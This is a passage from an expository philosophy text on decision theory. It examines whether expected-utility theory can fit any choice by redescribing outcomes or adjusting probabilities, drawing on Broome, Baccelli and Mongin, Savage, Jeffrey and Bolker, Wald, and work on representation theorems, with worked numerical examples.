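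Broome replies to this charge of emptiness by limiting how finely outcomes can be divided. Under his principle of individuation, two outcomes are different if the difference between them could rationally justify preferring one, and the same otherwise. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, also discusses an alternative remedy of Broome's, the requirement of indifference. It permits finer descriptions but requires indifference between outcomes when nothing about them justifies a preference. If Maurice has no good reason to care which alternative he turned down, his preferences are intransitive under either rule, because the principle of individuation treats his two ways of staying home as one outcome and the requirement of indifference gives them equal utility.

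Whether Maurice violates transitivity depends on whether fear of looking like a coward is a good reason to distinguish the outcomes. Two people could agree about everything he chooses and feels but disagree about whether he violates it, because one of them thinks such fears are silly. Allais's case needs the same kind of judgment. If it is rational to mind having given up a sure million, then winning nothing after giving it up is a different outcome from winning nothing when no sure million was available, and the choices can satisfy independence. If not, the two are the same outcome and the choices violate independence. In the parent's case, fairness is a plausible reason to distinguish two ways of getting a treat, but the year on the coin is not. Expected-utility theory combined with Broome's rule is therefore no longer neutral about what people want, because applying it requires judging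 which differences are worth caring about.

Broome thinks this defeats moderate Humeanism, the view that preferences must be consistent with one another but no single preference is irrational. A moderate Humean can't accept either of his remedies, because both rule out some preferences taken by themselves, and without a remedy the consistency requirements are empty. In *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993), which Mamou quotes, Broome concludes that the moderate Humean "must either become extreme or cease to be a Humean". Mamou thinks the moderate Humean can resist. Standard decision theory assumes that the description of a problem already captures everything relevant to the agent, so it doesn't address whether the description is legitimate. Mamou thinks this requires a separate theory of how agents represent their choices.

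The philosopher James Dreier suggested that Maurice may split the outcome only if he cares that staying home would mean turning down the mountains. If he hasn't noticed the cycle, or has noticed it and doesn't care, his preferences are irrational. Dreier's test is whether Maurice would prefer home-instead-of-Rome to mountaineering, a comparison he could never face in practice. Mamou objects that this test can miss the relevant feature. Mauricette has the same cycle, but hers arises because visiting Rome makes her homesick when she could have stayed home. She needs to split Rome rather than home, and she may well prefer mountaineering to staying home in any circumstances.

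Baccelli and Mongin also prefer a rule based on the agent's actual preferences to Broome's rule, because they find his word "rational" ambiguous. It could mean only that the guest's choices fit his wish to be polite, or also that politeness was appropriate at that table. But they add that actual preferences are hard to establish. One can ask a guest about the last apple, but someone facing Allais's choices may not understand the question of whether winning nothing in one choice is a different outcome from winning nothing in the other.

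### How the redescriptions hold up

Baccelli and Mongin's main objections apply even when splitting an outcome is legitimate. They consider a redescription trivial when it saves the threatened axiom only by making it no longer apply to the choices. They find some redescriptions incomplete, because these relabel one outcome but not others to which the same reason applies. Redescriptions also tend to be insular, meaning that they don't draw on existing theories of the features they mention. Baccelli and Mongin therefore develop each proposal using decision theory and check whether these defects disappear.

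Sen's cases partly pass this test. In one, a polite agent takes the second-largest slice of cake, so she picks the medium slice when there are three and the small slice when only the small and medium are available. Walter Bossert and Kotaro Suzumura's theory of norms handles this with a function that lists the forbidden options in each menu. The redescription then belongs to a general theory and leaves nothing out. But the contraction property, rewritten to cover only permitted options, doesn't apply here. The norm forbids the medium slice in the smaller menu, so the property doesn't require the agent to choose it.

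In another of Sen's examples, the menu carries information. Someone accepts an invitation to tea at an acquaintance's home, but declines when the acquaintance offers a choice of tea or cocaine. Bossert treats "going for tea" as an option with an uncertain outcome, which could be tea in a house where people take cocaine or tea in one where they don't. Suppose tea in a cocaine-free house has a utility of 1, tea in the other kind −3, and staying away 0. If the guest initially thinks there is a 0.1 chance that people in the house take cocaine, going has an expected value of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−3) = 0.6. After the offer she is certain that they do, so going for tea is worth −3. Only her beliefs change, not the utilities, so this repair is less suspicious than introducing a penalty for one menu. Baccelli and Mongin still count the contraction property as only trivially satisfied, because the options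 in the two menus are no longer the same.

Baccelli and Mongin judge Allais's case more harshly. If the agent regrets missing what the other option would have paid, the split leaves some regret out. Someone who takes the sure million can regret it when one of balls 1 to 10 comes up, and someone who takes the 10 percent ticket can regret it when ball 11 comes up, because the other ticket would have paid a million. Baccelli and Mongin therefore try a complete rule, minimax regret. For each ball, it measures how far the agent's result falls short of the best result available, and it picks the option whose largest shortfall is smallest. With utilities of 0, 1 and 1.2 for the three amounts of money, the largest shortfall is 0.2 for both the sure million and the 11 percent ticket, and 1 for both the mixed gamble and the 10 percent ticket. The rule therefore picks the 11 percent ticket over the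 10 percent ticket, contrary to Allais.

More sophisticated regret rules that compare options ball by ball give the same answer in both choices, because the agent never has anything to regret on balls 12 to 100. Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden's regret theory can reproduce Allais's choices, but only if a separate, independent draw decides the outcome of each option. The value of −2 can still be right if the agent minds having turned down a certainty, rather than having missed a million on the ball that came up.

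Disappointment does better at explaining the choices. It compares a result with what the same option might have paid if another ball had come up. Following the decision theorist David Bell, Baccelli and Mongin subtract a penalty that depends on how far a payment falls below the option's expected payment. The expected payment is $1.39 million for the mixed gamble and $0.5 million for the 10 percent ticket, so getting nothing is more disappointing after the mixed gamble. If a shortfall of more than $1 million costs 2 units of utility and smaller shortfalls cost nothing, the calculation again gives 0.99 against 1 for the mixed gamble, and 0.12 against 0.11 for the 10 percent ticket. (Baccelli and Mongin instead pick the option with the best worst case. That rule would actually favor the 11 percent ticket, because getting nothing from it is less disappointing.)

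Under this explanation, the sure-thing principle no longer holds for amounts of money. The value of drawing ball 11 in the mixed gamble now depends on what balls 12 to 100 would have paid, and the principle excludes that kind of dependence. Baccelli and Mongin conclude that a developed theory of regret or disappointment can keep the principle or reproduce Allais's choices, but not both. A defender of redescription can answer that the principle still holds for outcomes that include disappointment. It does, but only trivially, because the two pairs of options no longer match on ball 11 and so the principle doesn't apply to them. This is an objection to the principle rather than to the calculation, since the formula still implies both choices once the utilities are fixed.

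Daniel Ellsberg's case concerns probabilities. An urn holds one red ball and two others, each black or yellow in an unknown mix. Many people would rather bet $100 on red than on black, but would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". If they choose whichever bet is more likely to win, the first preference requires P(red) > P(black). The second requires P(black) + P(yellow) > P(red) + P(yellow), and so P(black) > P(red), which means no probability function fits both preferences. The usual explanation is that people prefer known odds. The chance of red is exactly 1/3 and that of black or yellow exactly 2/3, while the chances in the other two bets depend on the mix.

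The repair that Baccelli and Mongin find most successful separates uncertainty about which ball is drawn from uncertainty about what the urn contains. Number the balls 1, 2 and 3, with ball 1 red. Balls 2 and 3 can be both black, both yellow, or one of each in either order, which makes four possible mixes. Suppose the agent thinks that the four mixes are equally likely and that, for any mix, each ball is equally likely to be drawn. Let $100 have a utility of 1 and nothing a utility of 0. Second-order expected utility calculates a bet's expected utility for each mix, applies a curved function to it, and takes the expected value of the results over the mixes. With the square root as the curved function, the bets have the following values.

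| Bet | Chance of winning in the four mixes | Second-order value |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0.577 |
| Black | 2/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0 | 0.493 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3, 2/3, 2/3, 2/3 | 0.816 |
| Red or yellow | 1/3, 2/3, 2/3, 1 | 0.803 |

Both of Ellsberg's preferences follow, because the square root lowers a gamble's value when its possible chances are spread out. The sure-thing principle applies, non-trivially, at each of the two levels. Baccelli and Mongin stress that this result depends on redefining the states and the gambles as well as the outcomes, and on using a formula that is not a single expected-utility calculation. One can restore a single calculation by treating "a 1/3 chance of $100" as an outcome with a utility of 0.577. The Stanford entry describes a theory by Stefánsson and Bradley that takes a similar approach and lets agents value chances in their own right.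 The utility of a chance then need not be proportional to its size, though the formula still weights those utilities by ordinary probabilities.

### Schwarz's answer

In *Baccelli and Mongin (and others) on redescribing the outcomes*, Schwarz says he thinks the disagreement is largely verbal. Economists want to derive regularities such as the law of demand, so they define utility over material goods and expect it not to depend on how people acquire those goods. Philosophers mostly want a general account of how to pursue any goals in light of any information, so their utility function represents everything the agent ultimately cares about, which may include fairness, politeness, safety and regret. Schwarz sees no reason to treat amounts of money as the correct outcomes by default and everything else as a redescription.

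He also answers the complaint that redescriptions are ad hoc. Any expected-utility model has to specify how finely it divides outcomes, and there are systematic ways to do this. One is to use broad outcomes. Another is to make each outcome a proposition specific enough to settle everything the agent cares about. Under either method, if the agent cares about the difference between the two kinds of nothing, they are distinct outcomes before anyone considers Allais's choices.

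For the same reason, Schwarz rejects Broome's limit. Someone might prefer x to y, and pay to get x, when rationality requires indifference between them. If her utility function must treat them alike, she fails to maximize expected utility when she pays. Schwarz thinks it more accurate to say that she acts well given her desires, but that one of those desires is irrational. This moves the judgment about what is worth wanting from the description of outcomes to a separate assessment of desires. That judgment is still needed to determine whether her choice was reasonable all things considered.

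As for the charge of insularity, Schwarz isn't much interested in theories built for regret or ambiguity, because they allow too few kinds of goals. If he wanted a predictive model, he would try keeping the expected-utility rule and constraining the utility function. Richard Pettigrew has shown how to do this for one theory that gives extra weight to risk. Baccelli and Mongin doubt that it would be practical for regret.

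Schwarz accepts that his own model is compatible with any behavior, since one can always imagine an agent whose only goal is to behave in just that way. His answer therefore defends the universal claim, but the claim predicts nothing without further assumptions about what a particular agent wants. For example, someone who assigns −2 to losing after giving up a sure million should accept the mixed gamble when the chance of winning nothing falls to half of 1 percent, while someone whose only goal is to make Allais's two choices has no preference about that gamble.

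## Outcomes that can arise from only one act or one menu

A penalty of 5 for a broken promise describes Ann only if something about her determines the number. Savage's theorem can be used to derive such numbers, along with an agent's probabilities, from her preferences, but only if she ranks every function from states to outcomes, including those that match no act she could perform. Once an outcome includes the act that led to it, hardly any of these functions is an act she could perform.

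### What the extra acts are for

*Qualitative Decision Theory with Sugeno Integrals* (2013) explains that Savage's derivation relies mainly on two kinds of act. A constant act yields the same outcome in every state, so preferences between constant acts rank the outcomes. A binary act yields one outcome if some event occurs and another if it doesn't. Someone who would rather win $100 if it rains than if it snows presumably thinks rain is more probable.

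Savage also assumes that, for any two acts and any event, there is an act that gives the first act's outcomes if the event occurs and the second act's outcomes otherwise. Gaifman and Liu (2018) note in *A Simpler and More Realistic Subjective Decision Theory* that he never states this assumption or the assumption that every outcome has a constant act.

Constant acts cause problems in Savage's own examples, even when outcomes don't include acts or menus. In one example, a cook may end up with a six-egg omelet, and the constant act for that outcome would produce the omelet even when the sixth egg is rotten. In another, which Gaifman and Liu (2015) discuss in *Context-Dependent Utilities*, a woman going on a picnic can afford either a bathing suit or a tennis racket. She could own a racket in any state, but its value to her depends on whether the picnic is near water. Savage therefore describes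 the outcomes more fully, for instance as "a refreshing swim with friends". Each outcome then has a stable value, but a constant act would have to let her enjoy the swim while she sits on the beach with her new racket.

Sums of money would avoid the problem, because a person can receive any sum in any state. But Gaifman and Liu doubt that a six-egg omelet has a clear monetary equivalent for a cook whose task is to finish making it. They add that converting everything to money first would remove the theory's main attraction, which is that it can evaluate things other than money.

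### Counting Ann's acts

Ann can keep her promise or break it, and her plan would either work or fail. On the broad description there are four outcomes:

- she keeps the promise and gets 6, and the plan would have worked
- she keeps the promise and gets 6, and the plan would have failed
- she breaks the promise and gets 10, and the plan works
- she breaks the promise and gets 0, and the plan fails

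A function assigns one of the four outcomes to each of the two states, so there are 4 × 4 = 16 functions. Ann can perform two of them. Two more are consistent, but she would have to know the state before she acted, because in one she breaks the promise only if the plan would work, and in the other only if it would fail. Each of the other twelve, which include all four constant acts, assigns at least one outcome to a state that contradicts it.

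Leaving the plan's prospects out of the description reduces the outcomes to three and the functions to nine. Ann can still perform only two of them, though one, keeping the promise for a certain 6, is now a constant act. If the description mentions the promise, "having broken the promise" cannot result from keeping it. That would be a contradiction, whereas the cook's omelet would take a miracle. The share of functions the agent can perform shrinks as problems grow. With three acts and three states, the broad description gives nine outcomes and 9³ = 729 functions, of which the agent can perform three.

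Labeling outcomes by menu has the same effect. Sen's polite guest can never choose between taking the last apple and taking an apple that leaves another in the bowl, because the last apple is never offered alongside others.

### Preferences about choices nobody could face

Broome calls a preference practical when the agent could face the choice it concerns. Maurice has three practical preferences, and splitting home into two outcomes turns his cycle into a chain. Transitivity then adds three further preferences, such as one that ranks home, chosen instead of Rome, above mountaineering. Maurice could never face any of these three choices, so nothing he does can violate transitivity. In a passage that Mamou quotes, Broome concludes that even a moderate Humean must accept that rationality permits "any pattern of practical preferences whatsoever".

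Non-practical preferences also matter for the utilities. The guest's choices were consistent with utilities of −1 for the last apple, 0 for nothing and 1 for an ordinary apple, but they are equally consistent with −100, 0 and 1. He can't determine which set is right by comparing the two apples directly.

A gamble might distinguish the two sets of utilities. Suppose the bowl is covered and holds one apple with probability p and two otherwise. He should reach in if p is below 1/2 under the first set, and only if p is below 1/101 under the second. So choices can sometimes show how far apart two outcomes are in utility, even if the outcomes never appear on the same menu. But this assumes that taking the last apple by accident is as bad as taking it knowingly. If he minds only taking it knowingly, the gamble measures the utility of a different outcome, taking it by accident.

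One could accept non-practical preferences. Ann can surely prefer a life in which she kept her word to one in which she broke it and did well, without imagining an act that guarantees either in every state. But Savage's full domain requires her to rank such acts too. As Gaifman and Liu describe the requirement, the cook must take the miraculous omelet seriously enough to rank it alongside the real possibilities, not just imagine it. An online post, *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, makes the same complaint with a starker example, in which an agent must rank the act of making a nuclear attack depend on a coin flip.

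Imagined preferences are also doubtful evidence of what explains the real ones. Dreier's test asked whether Maurice would prefer "home instead of Rome" to mountaineering. Mamou's Alanis passes this test, but her cycle has the same cause as Mauricette's, so Rome is the outcome she needs to split. Dreier could require Alanis to check every imagined comparison, but Mamou thinks it implausible that Alanis must do this before her choices can count as rational.

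A more radical option is to stop deriving the utilities of outcomes from preferences between acts. *Subjective Expected Utility and Psychological Gambles* (2023) starts with two functions, one that assigns values to acts and one that assigns values to outcomes. Usually the second is obtained by applying the first to constant acts, but this fails when the domain lacks some of the acts with finitely many outcomes. Separate functions suit a case in which an agent chooses by her own values while the person she acts for judges the results. In Ann's case, the value of a broken promise would have to come from something other than her preferences between acts, perhaps from what she says about promises.

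### Using only the acts an agent can perform

If Ann can choose only between her two real acts, we learn only that she prefers keeping her promise to breaking it. Penalties of 5 and 50 both fit that preference. Observing her choices about more promises would narrow the range. If the plan always has a 0.8 chance of success and Ann starts breaking promises once the reward exceeds 13.75, her penalty is 0.8 × 13.75 − 6 = 5. That inference assumes that benefits count at face value, that she accepts the stated odds, and that breaking a promise is equally bad whatever the reward.

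Gaifman and Liu say that when there are finitely many events, preferences usually constrain the probabilities and utilities without determining them. One exception is that someone who is indifferent between winning a prize if an event occurs and winning it if the event doesn't occur must give the event a probability of one half.

Even if Ann could rank all sixteen functions, this would not be enough for a unique representation. Chu and Halpern point out that Savage's first five postulates don't yield one even when the domain contains every act with finitely many outcomes. His sixth postulate requires that the agent can divide the states into events as improbable as she likes, which takes infinitely many events. In practice one would add dice or coin tosses to Ann's problem, so that she can compare her plan with gambles at finely graded odds.

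### Two constant acts instead of all of them

Gaifman and Liu show that Savage's theory needs only two constant acts, as long as the agent prefers one to the other. The outcomes of these two acts set the zero and unit of the utility scale, and bets that yield one outcome or the other determine the agent's probabilities, as in Savage's own proof. The agent then values every other outcome within the states where it can occur.

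Suppose Ann's outcomes mention the benefit and the promise but not the plan's prospects. Let keeping the promise and getting 6 have a utility of 1, and keeping it and getting nothing a utility of 0. Both can happen whether or not the plan would work. To find the utility of "10, promise broken", we ask Ann to compare two arrangements:

- If the plan would work, she breaks the promise and gets 10. Otherwise she keeps it and gets nothing.
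- If the plan would work and a fair die doesn't show a six, she keeps the promise and gets 6. Otherwise she keeps it and gets nothing.

If Ann is indifferent between the two arrangements, their expected utilities are equal. The first has an expected utility of 0.8 × u and the second has 0.8 × 5/6 = 2/3, so u is 5/6. In the earlier units, where keeping the promise and getting 6 had a utility of 6, u is 5, which is a benefit of 10 minus a penalty of 5. Ann never had to imagine a failed plan that pays 10.

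In general, if an act yields outcome x in event A, and the unit prize in a smaller event B within A is just as good, then

u(x) = P(B) / P(A)

and a similar comparison covers outcomes worse than the zero or better than the unit. This gives a utility to every feasible outcome, meaning one that some act produces in an event the agent doesn't regard as having zero probability. Expected utility then ranks all acts with finitely many outcomes. Savage resisted stopping there, because the same reasoning seemed to make infinite sets irrelevant to all applied mathematics. Gaifman and Liu reply that his theory has a philosophical aim, to explain personal probability, and that people choose between finitely many options with finitely many consequences.

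Gaifman and Liu's 2015 version assigns a utility to an outcome together with the event in which it occurs. Two acts can then differ in value even if they give the same outcomes with the same probabilities, and Gaifman and Liu accept this.

Gaifman and Liu's method still requires cutting and pasting acts, which is a serious limitation when outcomes are redescribed. The first arrangement requires Ann to break her promise exactly when the plan would work. She could do that if someone told her beforehand whether it would work, but then she would no longer be gambling with a promise, and she may mind the gambling too. The parent's coin is a harder case. Suppose we keep "the son gets the treat by a fair toss" on heads but give neither child anything on tails. The toss is then no longer a fair way of choosing between the children, so the outcome on heads has changed as well. The method works for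 outcomes confined to certain states, like the omelet, but not for outcomes that describe the whole act. And if outcomes include the state itself, as fully broad ones do, there aren't even the two constant acts that the method needs to start.

### Acts as propositions

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey avoided constant acts altogether. In his theory, for which the mathematician Ethan Bolker supplied the representation theorem in 1966, the agent ranks propositions, and an act is the proposition that she performs it. Each proposition α has a probability P(α) and a desirability V(α). In the form that Mongin and Baccelli (2020) give in *Expected Utility Theory, Jeffrey's Decision Theory, and the Paradoxes*, if α and β can't both be true, then

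V(α or β) = [P(α)V(α) + P(β)V(β)] / [P(α) + P(β)].

The desirability of a proposition is thus an average over the ways it could be true. Suppose Ann gives a probability of 0.5 to keeping her promise, 0.4 to breaking it and succeeding, and 0.1 to breaking it and failing. With the penalty included, success has a desirability of 5 and failure −5, so breaking has

(0.4 × 5 + 0.1 × (−5)) / 0.5 = 3

as before, against 6 for keeping. The fact that she broke the promise is already part of the proposition, and nobody asks what it would be like for it to result from keeping one. Ann also assigns probabilities to her own acts, which Savage's theory has no place for. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* counts both features in the theory's favor, and adds that it can accommodate causal versions of decision theory.

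What Jeffrey loses is the uniqueness of the numbers. Let us subtract 4.5 from Ann's desirabilities, so that the proposition that is true whatever happens has a desirability of 0. Now choose a positive number a, and a number c for which the factor k(α) = 1 + cV(α) is positive for every proposition. By Bolker's theorem, the pairs P′ and V′ that represent the same preferences are exactly those of the form

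P′(α) = k(α) × P(α), V′(α) = a × V(α) / k(α).

With a = 1 and c = −0.2, Ann's numbers change as follows.

| Proposition | P | V | P′ | V′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She keeps the promise | 0.50 | 1.5 | 0.35 | 2.14 |
| She breaks it and the plan works | 0.40 | 0.5 | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| She breaks it and the plan fails | 0.10 | −9.5 | 0.29 | −3.28 |
| She breaks it | 0.50 | −1.5 | 0.65 | −1.15 |

Ann ranks the four propositions in the same order in both versions, and her ranking of all other propositions is also the same as long as none has an original desirability of 5 or more. But she thinks the plan, if she tries it, has an 80 percent chance of working (0.4/0.5) in the first version and only about a 55 percent chance (0.36/0.65) in the second. Her full set of preferences would distinguish the two versions in Savage's theory, but not in Jeffrey's.

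Bolker showed that the usual uniqueness returns if desirabilities have neither an upper nor a lower limit, since any c other than 0 would then make some probability negative. Mongin and Baccelli find this condition artificial, and object that it restricts the numbers instead of the preferences they represent. James Joyce instead adds a second ranking, which orders propositions by how probable the agent thinks they are, and requires it to cohere with her preferences. This restores uniqueness, but beliefs then no longer come from preferences alone. Joyce welcomes that, because he denies that the laws of rational belief rest on the laws of rational desire. Mongin and Baccelli consider it a departure from the main tradition of decision theory.

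In *Decision Theory with a Human Face* (2017), Richard Bradley uses Jeffrey's theory to argue that expected-utility theory requires more than rationality does. He recovers a formula like Savage's by giving propositions more internal structure. In their critique of the book, Mongin and Baccelli point out that this formula no longer holds when P and V are replaced with P′ and V′. They also think that using propositions for acts, states and outcomes alike blurs a distinction that any solution to Savage's difficulties would have to keep.

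Bolker's assumptions are also stronger than the theory's supporters suggest. Under the averaging axiom, an agent who prefers one of α and β to the other ranks "α or β" between them, which seems reasonable. The impartiality axiom in effect tests whether two equally desirable propositions are equally probable by combining each with a third. Bolker and Jeffrey both admitted that the main justification for impartiality is that the theorem needs it, though Mongin and Baccelli concede that one of Savage's postulates may be no better justified.

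Bolker also requires that every proposition divide into more specific ones without end. This is hard to reconcile with broad outcomes, because a proposition that described everything true in a world could not divide further. There are versions of the theorem for finitely many propositions, but they have no uniqueness result.

Finally, averaging can't assign a desirability to a proposition with a probability of zero. If Ann never breaks promises and is certain of this, she gives a probability of zero to "Ann breaks her promise". The proposition then has no place in the desirability ranking, so the ranking can't explain why she avoids making it true.

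## Choosing the probabilities to fit the procedure

In Jeffrey's theory, Ann's preferences left open whether she gives her plan an 80 or a 55 percent chance of working. This freedom suggests another kind of rewriting, which keeps the utilities fixed and adjusts the probabilities until the calculation agrees with the procedure. Lowering the plan's chance of success was enough to match Ann's original choice. The method fails when breaking the promise brings 7 for certain. Breaking it is then better than keeping it in every state, so it has the higher expected value whatever the probabilities are.

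### Maximin and an opponent who moves second

Maximin, which picks the act with the best worst case, runs into a less obvious limit. Suppose there are two states and three acts with the following utilities.

| Act | State 1 | State 2 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| b | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| c | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Maximin picks c. If state 1 has probability p, the expected value of a is 10p and that of b is 10(1 − p). These add up to 10, so at least one is 5 or more, while c is worth 1 at any p. So no fixed probability makes c the best act, even though neither a nor b beats it in both states.

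The calculation can match maximin if the probabilities may vary with the act. Suppose state 2 is certain if the agent picks a, and state 1 is certain if she picks b. Then a and b are each worth 0, and c is worth 1. (In this menu, any probability above 0.9 for the bad state would be enough.) The general method is to give probability 1, for each act, to a state in which that act does worst. Each act's expected value then equals its worst-case utility in every menu, so the calculation reproduces maximin without changing the utilities.

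Someone would have these probabilities if she faced an opponent who sees her move and responds to it. A commenter on *Random variables and Evidential Decision Theory* makes the same point about zero-sum games. Minimizing the opponent's maximum gain reduces to an expected-value calculation if the opponent always takes his best option. Without that assumption, the player needs probabilities for what an intelligent adversary will do, which the commenter considers difficult to obtain.

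The assumption is reasonable against a good chess player. It is much stranger if the two states are the sides of a coin that has already landed, because the agent would have to be certain of tails while she considers a and certain of heads while she considers b. Someone who uses maximin because she has no idea of the odds has neither belief, but the rewriting represents her caution as a belief about the coin.

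### Wald's complete class theorem

In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald worked out how far fixed probabilities can go. His agent has a set of strategies, each with a known expected payoff in each state. She may also randomize between strategies, and the payoff of such a mixture in a given state is the weighted average of the payoffs of its parts. One strategy dominates another if it is at least as good in every state and better in at least one. (Wald worked with losses to minimize, and his strategies specify an act for each observation the agent might make first.)

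According to the complete class theorem, every undominated strategy maximizes expected value for some assignment of probabilities to the states, provided that there are finitely many states and all mixtures of strategies are available. Statisticians call such an assignment a prior.

The proof is geometric. With n states, each strategy is a point with n coordinates, one payoff per state. Because mixtures are available, the set of available points is convex, meaning that it contains the line segment between any two of its points. Take an undominated point x. The points better than x in every state form a second convex set, which doesn't overlap the first because any shared point would dominate x. A flat surface (a line, if there are two states) therefore separates the two sets. For some set of weights, all points on this surface have the same weighted sum of payoffs, and no available point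 has a higher sum than any of the better points. None of the weights can be negative, because the better points extend without limit in each coordinate and a negative weight would make some of their sums as low as we like. Dividing the weights by their total turns them into probabilities. Some of the better points lie as close to x as we like, so no available point has a higher expected value than x.

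The theorem doesn't cover the act c because a mixture dominates it. Tossing a fair coin to choose between a and b has an expected utility of 5 in each state, and c gives only 1. If we replace c with an act d that gives 6 in both states, no mixture dominates it, and d maximizes expected value for any p from 0.4 to 0.6. Maximin also picks d, so we can't tell from this choice which of the two rules the agent follows.

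Even under maximin, c is no longer the best choice once the coin toss counts as an option worth 5 in each state. This assumes that the imagined opponent picks the state without seeing how the coin lands. If he sees the result first, he can always pick the state that gives the agent 0, and c is best again.

The theorem gives a prior for each decision problem separately. When the only options are a and c, an agent who uses maximin chooses c, which maximizes expected value if p is at most 0.1. When the only options are b and c, she again chooses c, but maximizing expected value now requires p to be at least 0.9. Both choices are undominated, but no single prior fits both. An agent can therefore satisfy Wald's condition in every menu even though no fixed probabilities and utilities represent all her choices.

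Wald's result also holds the payoffs and the list of states fixed. Suppose the numbers in the table are amounts of money, and the agent's utilities for 0, 1 and 10 are 0, 1 and 1.5. With equal probabilities, a and b each have an expected utility of 0.75 and c has 1, so c is no longer dominated. If the list of possible payoffs is finite and every state has a positive probability, an expected-utility maximizer whose utility function curves sharply enough always chooses an act that maximin permits. The two rules still differ, because maximin ranks a equal to an act that pays 0 in both states, while the expected-utility maximizer prefers a.

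Adding a state can have the same effect. Suppose the observer overlooked a third state, in which a and b give −20 and c still gives 1. With probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, a and b each have an expected value of 0.4 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 0, and c is the best act. An observer who considered only the first two states would call the choice of c indefensible, when the agent was just guarding against the third.

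Even where the theorem applies, the prior comes from the position of x among the available points, and the proof doesn't use the agent's beliefs. The agent may pick d without any opinion about whether p lies between 0.4 and 0.6.

### Probabilities that utilities can cancel out

Expected value depends on a state's probability only through its product with the utility of the outcome in that state. If the utility of an outcome can vary with the state, which economists call state-dependent utility, different probabilities can therefore produce the same choices. For example, doubling a state's probability and halving the utility of every outcome in it leaves each product, and so every choice, unchanged. The probabilities must still add up to 1, so other states need lower probabilities and proportionally higher utilities.

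*Realism and Representations in Decision Theory*, an undated draft on the philosopher Edward Elliott's website, gives a short general proof. Start with probabilities P and utilities u, and suppose for simplicity that every state has a positive probability. Choose any other probabilities Q that are also positive in every state, and let the new utility of outcome o in state s be

v(o, s) = [P(s) / Q(s)] × u(o)

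Then Q(s) × v(o, s) = P(s) × u(o) in every state, so every act keeps its expected value. If Ann counts a broken promise as −5, we can halve the probability that the plan works and triple the probability that it fails.

| | Plan works | Plan fails | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original probability | 0.8 | 0.2 | |
| Utility of keeping | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Utility of breaking | 5 | −5 | 3 |
| New probability | 0.4 | 0.6 | |
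| Utility of keeping | 12 | 2 | 6 |
| Utility of breaking | 10 | −1.67 | 3 |

In the second version, Ann thinks the plan will probably fail, but she still makes all the same choices. We could also give every state the same probability and adjust the utilities so that her choices stay the same. With state-dependent utilities, choosing probabilities for an agent therefore doesn't constrain her behavior, because almost any probabilities can be made to fit it.

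Utilities can vary with the state for ordinary reasons. A woman might be indifferent between receiving $100 next year if she is ill and receiving $100 if she is healthy. She may think the two equally likely and value the money equally in both. Or she may put the chance of illness at 0.2 and expect money to be worth four times as much to her if she is ill, since 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 × 1. We can't find out which is true by offering her more bets of this kind.

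Savage's theorem produces a unique set of probabilities because its representation assigns an outcome the same utility in every state. Broad outcomes make this requirement ineffective. If "6, and the plan would have worked" and "6, and the plan would have failed" are two outcomes, each can occur in only one state, and the formula allows them to have utilities of 12 and 2. Redescribing the outcomes this way makes it easier to fit Ann's choices, but her beliefs become harder to infer from them.

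### Reading beliefs off a representation

State-dependent utilities at least keep the expected-value formula and the laws of probability. In *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief*, Lyle Zynda (2000) showed that an agent's preferences don't even establish that her degrees of belief obey those laws. He concludes that an agent who can be represented as having subjective probabilities doesn't necessarily have them.

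In his example, we replace each probability P(s) with a degree of belief b(s) = 9P(s) + 1. Ann's confidence that the plan will work becomes 8.2 and her confidence that it will fail becomes 2.8. Her confidence in a certainty is 10, so these numbers violate the rule that the probabilities of two exclusive possibilities add up to the probability that one or the other is true. To compensate, we change the combining rule as well and subtract the utility once in each state:

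value of a = Σₛ [b(s) × u(o(a, s)) − u(o(a, s))]

Breaking the promise then scores (8.2 × 5 − 5) + (2.8 × (−5) + 5) = 27, and keeping it scores (8.2 × 6 − 6) + (2.8 × 6 − 6) = 54. Both scores are nine times their former values, so Ann's preferences do not change.

One response is to count as real only what all such representations have in common. Zynda argues that they share an order of likelihood. Ann would really think that success is more likely than failure, but the claim that she thinks it four times as likely would be a product of our notation. This response does not cover the state-dependent version of Ann, because that version reverses even the order.

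Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, object that a ranking of propositions by likelihood is not enough to capture degrees of belief. Hardly anyone needs to deliberate about whether to stake a prize on 2 + 2 = 4 or on George W. Bush being an alien. Choosing between Bush and Dick Cheney as the alien takes a little more thought. The obvious explanation is that the degrees of belief are far apart in the first case and close together in the second, but a ranking doesn't include how far apart they are.

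Their larger objection is to inferring a state of mind from a representation. A bank machine's behavior can be described as that of a tireless human teller, but the machine still isn't a human teller. They also imagine that Sherlock Holmes, who maximizes expected utility, suffers a blow to the head that gives him the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty but leaves his preferences between acts unchanged. He now wants Irene Adler to be in danger and is confident that a certain plan would endanger her, yet he prefers the plan that keeps her safe. Because his preferences are the same, the theorem assigns him the same probabilities and utilities as before the blow, although they no longer match his beliefs and desires.

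Someone who thinks that beliefs and desires are just dispositions to choose will reply that the case is impossible. Meacham and Weisberg answer that this reply adds an assumption that isn't in the theorem and can be read in two ways. On the first reading, it is an empirical claim that the fitted numbers describe people's actual beliefs and desires, and the evidence is against it. Many people will drive across town to save $10 on $50 worth of groceries but not on a $2,295 computer. A love of bargains could explain this, but if every habit and bias counts as part of utility, the claim that people maximize utility becomes trivial.

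Alternatively, the assumption may define "degree of belief" and "utility" as whatever numbers the theorem assigns. Anyone who has degrees of belief and utilities, so defined, automatically maximizes expected utility, so advising her to do so is pointless. Advising people to acquire such numbers wouldn't help either. As Meacham and Weisberg point out, every option maximizes expected utility for some pair of probability and utility functions, so this advice doesn't favor any option over another. Under this definition, the claim that any choice can be rewritten as an expected-value calculation counts against using the calculation as a guide.

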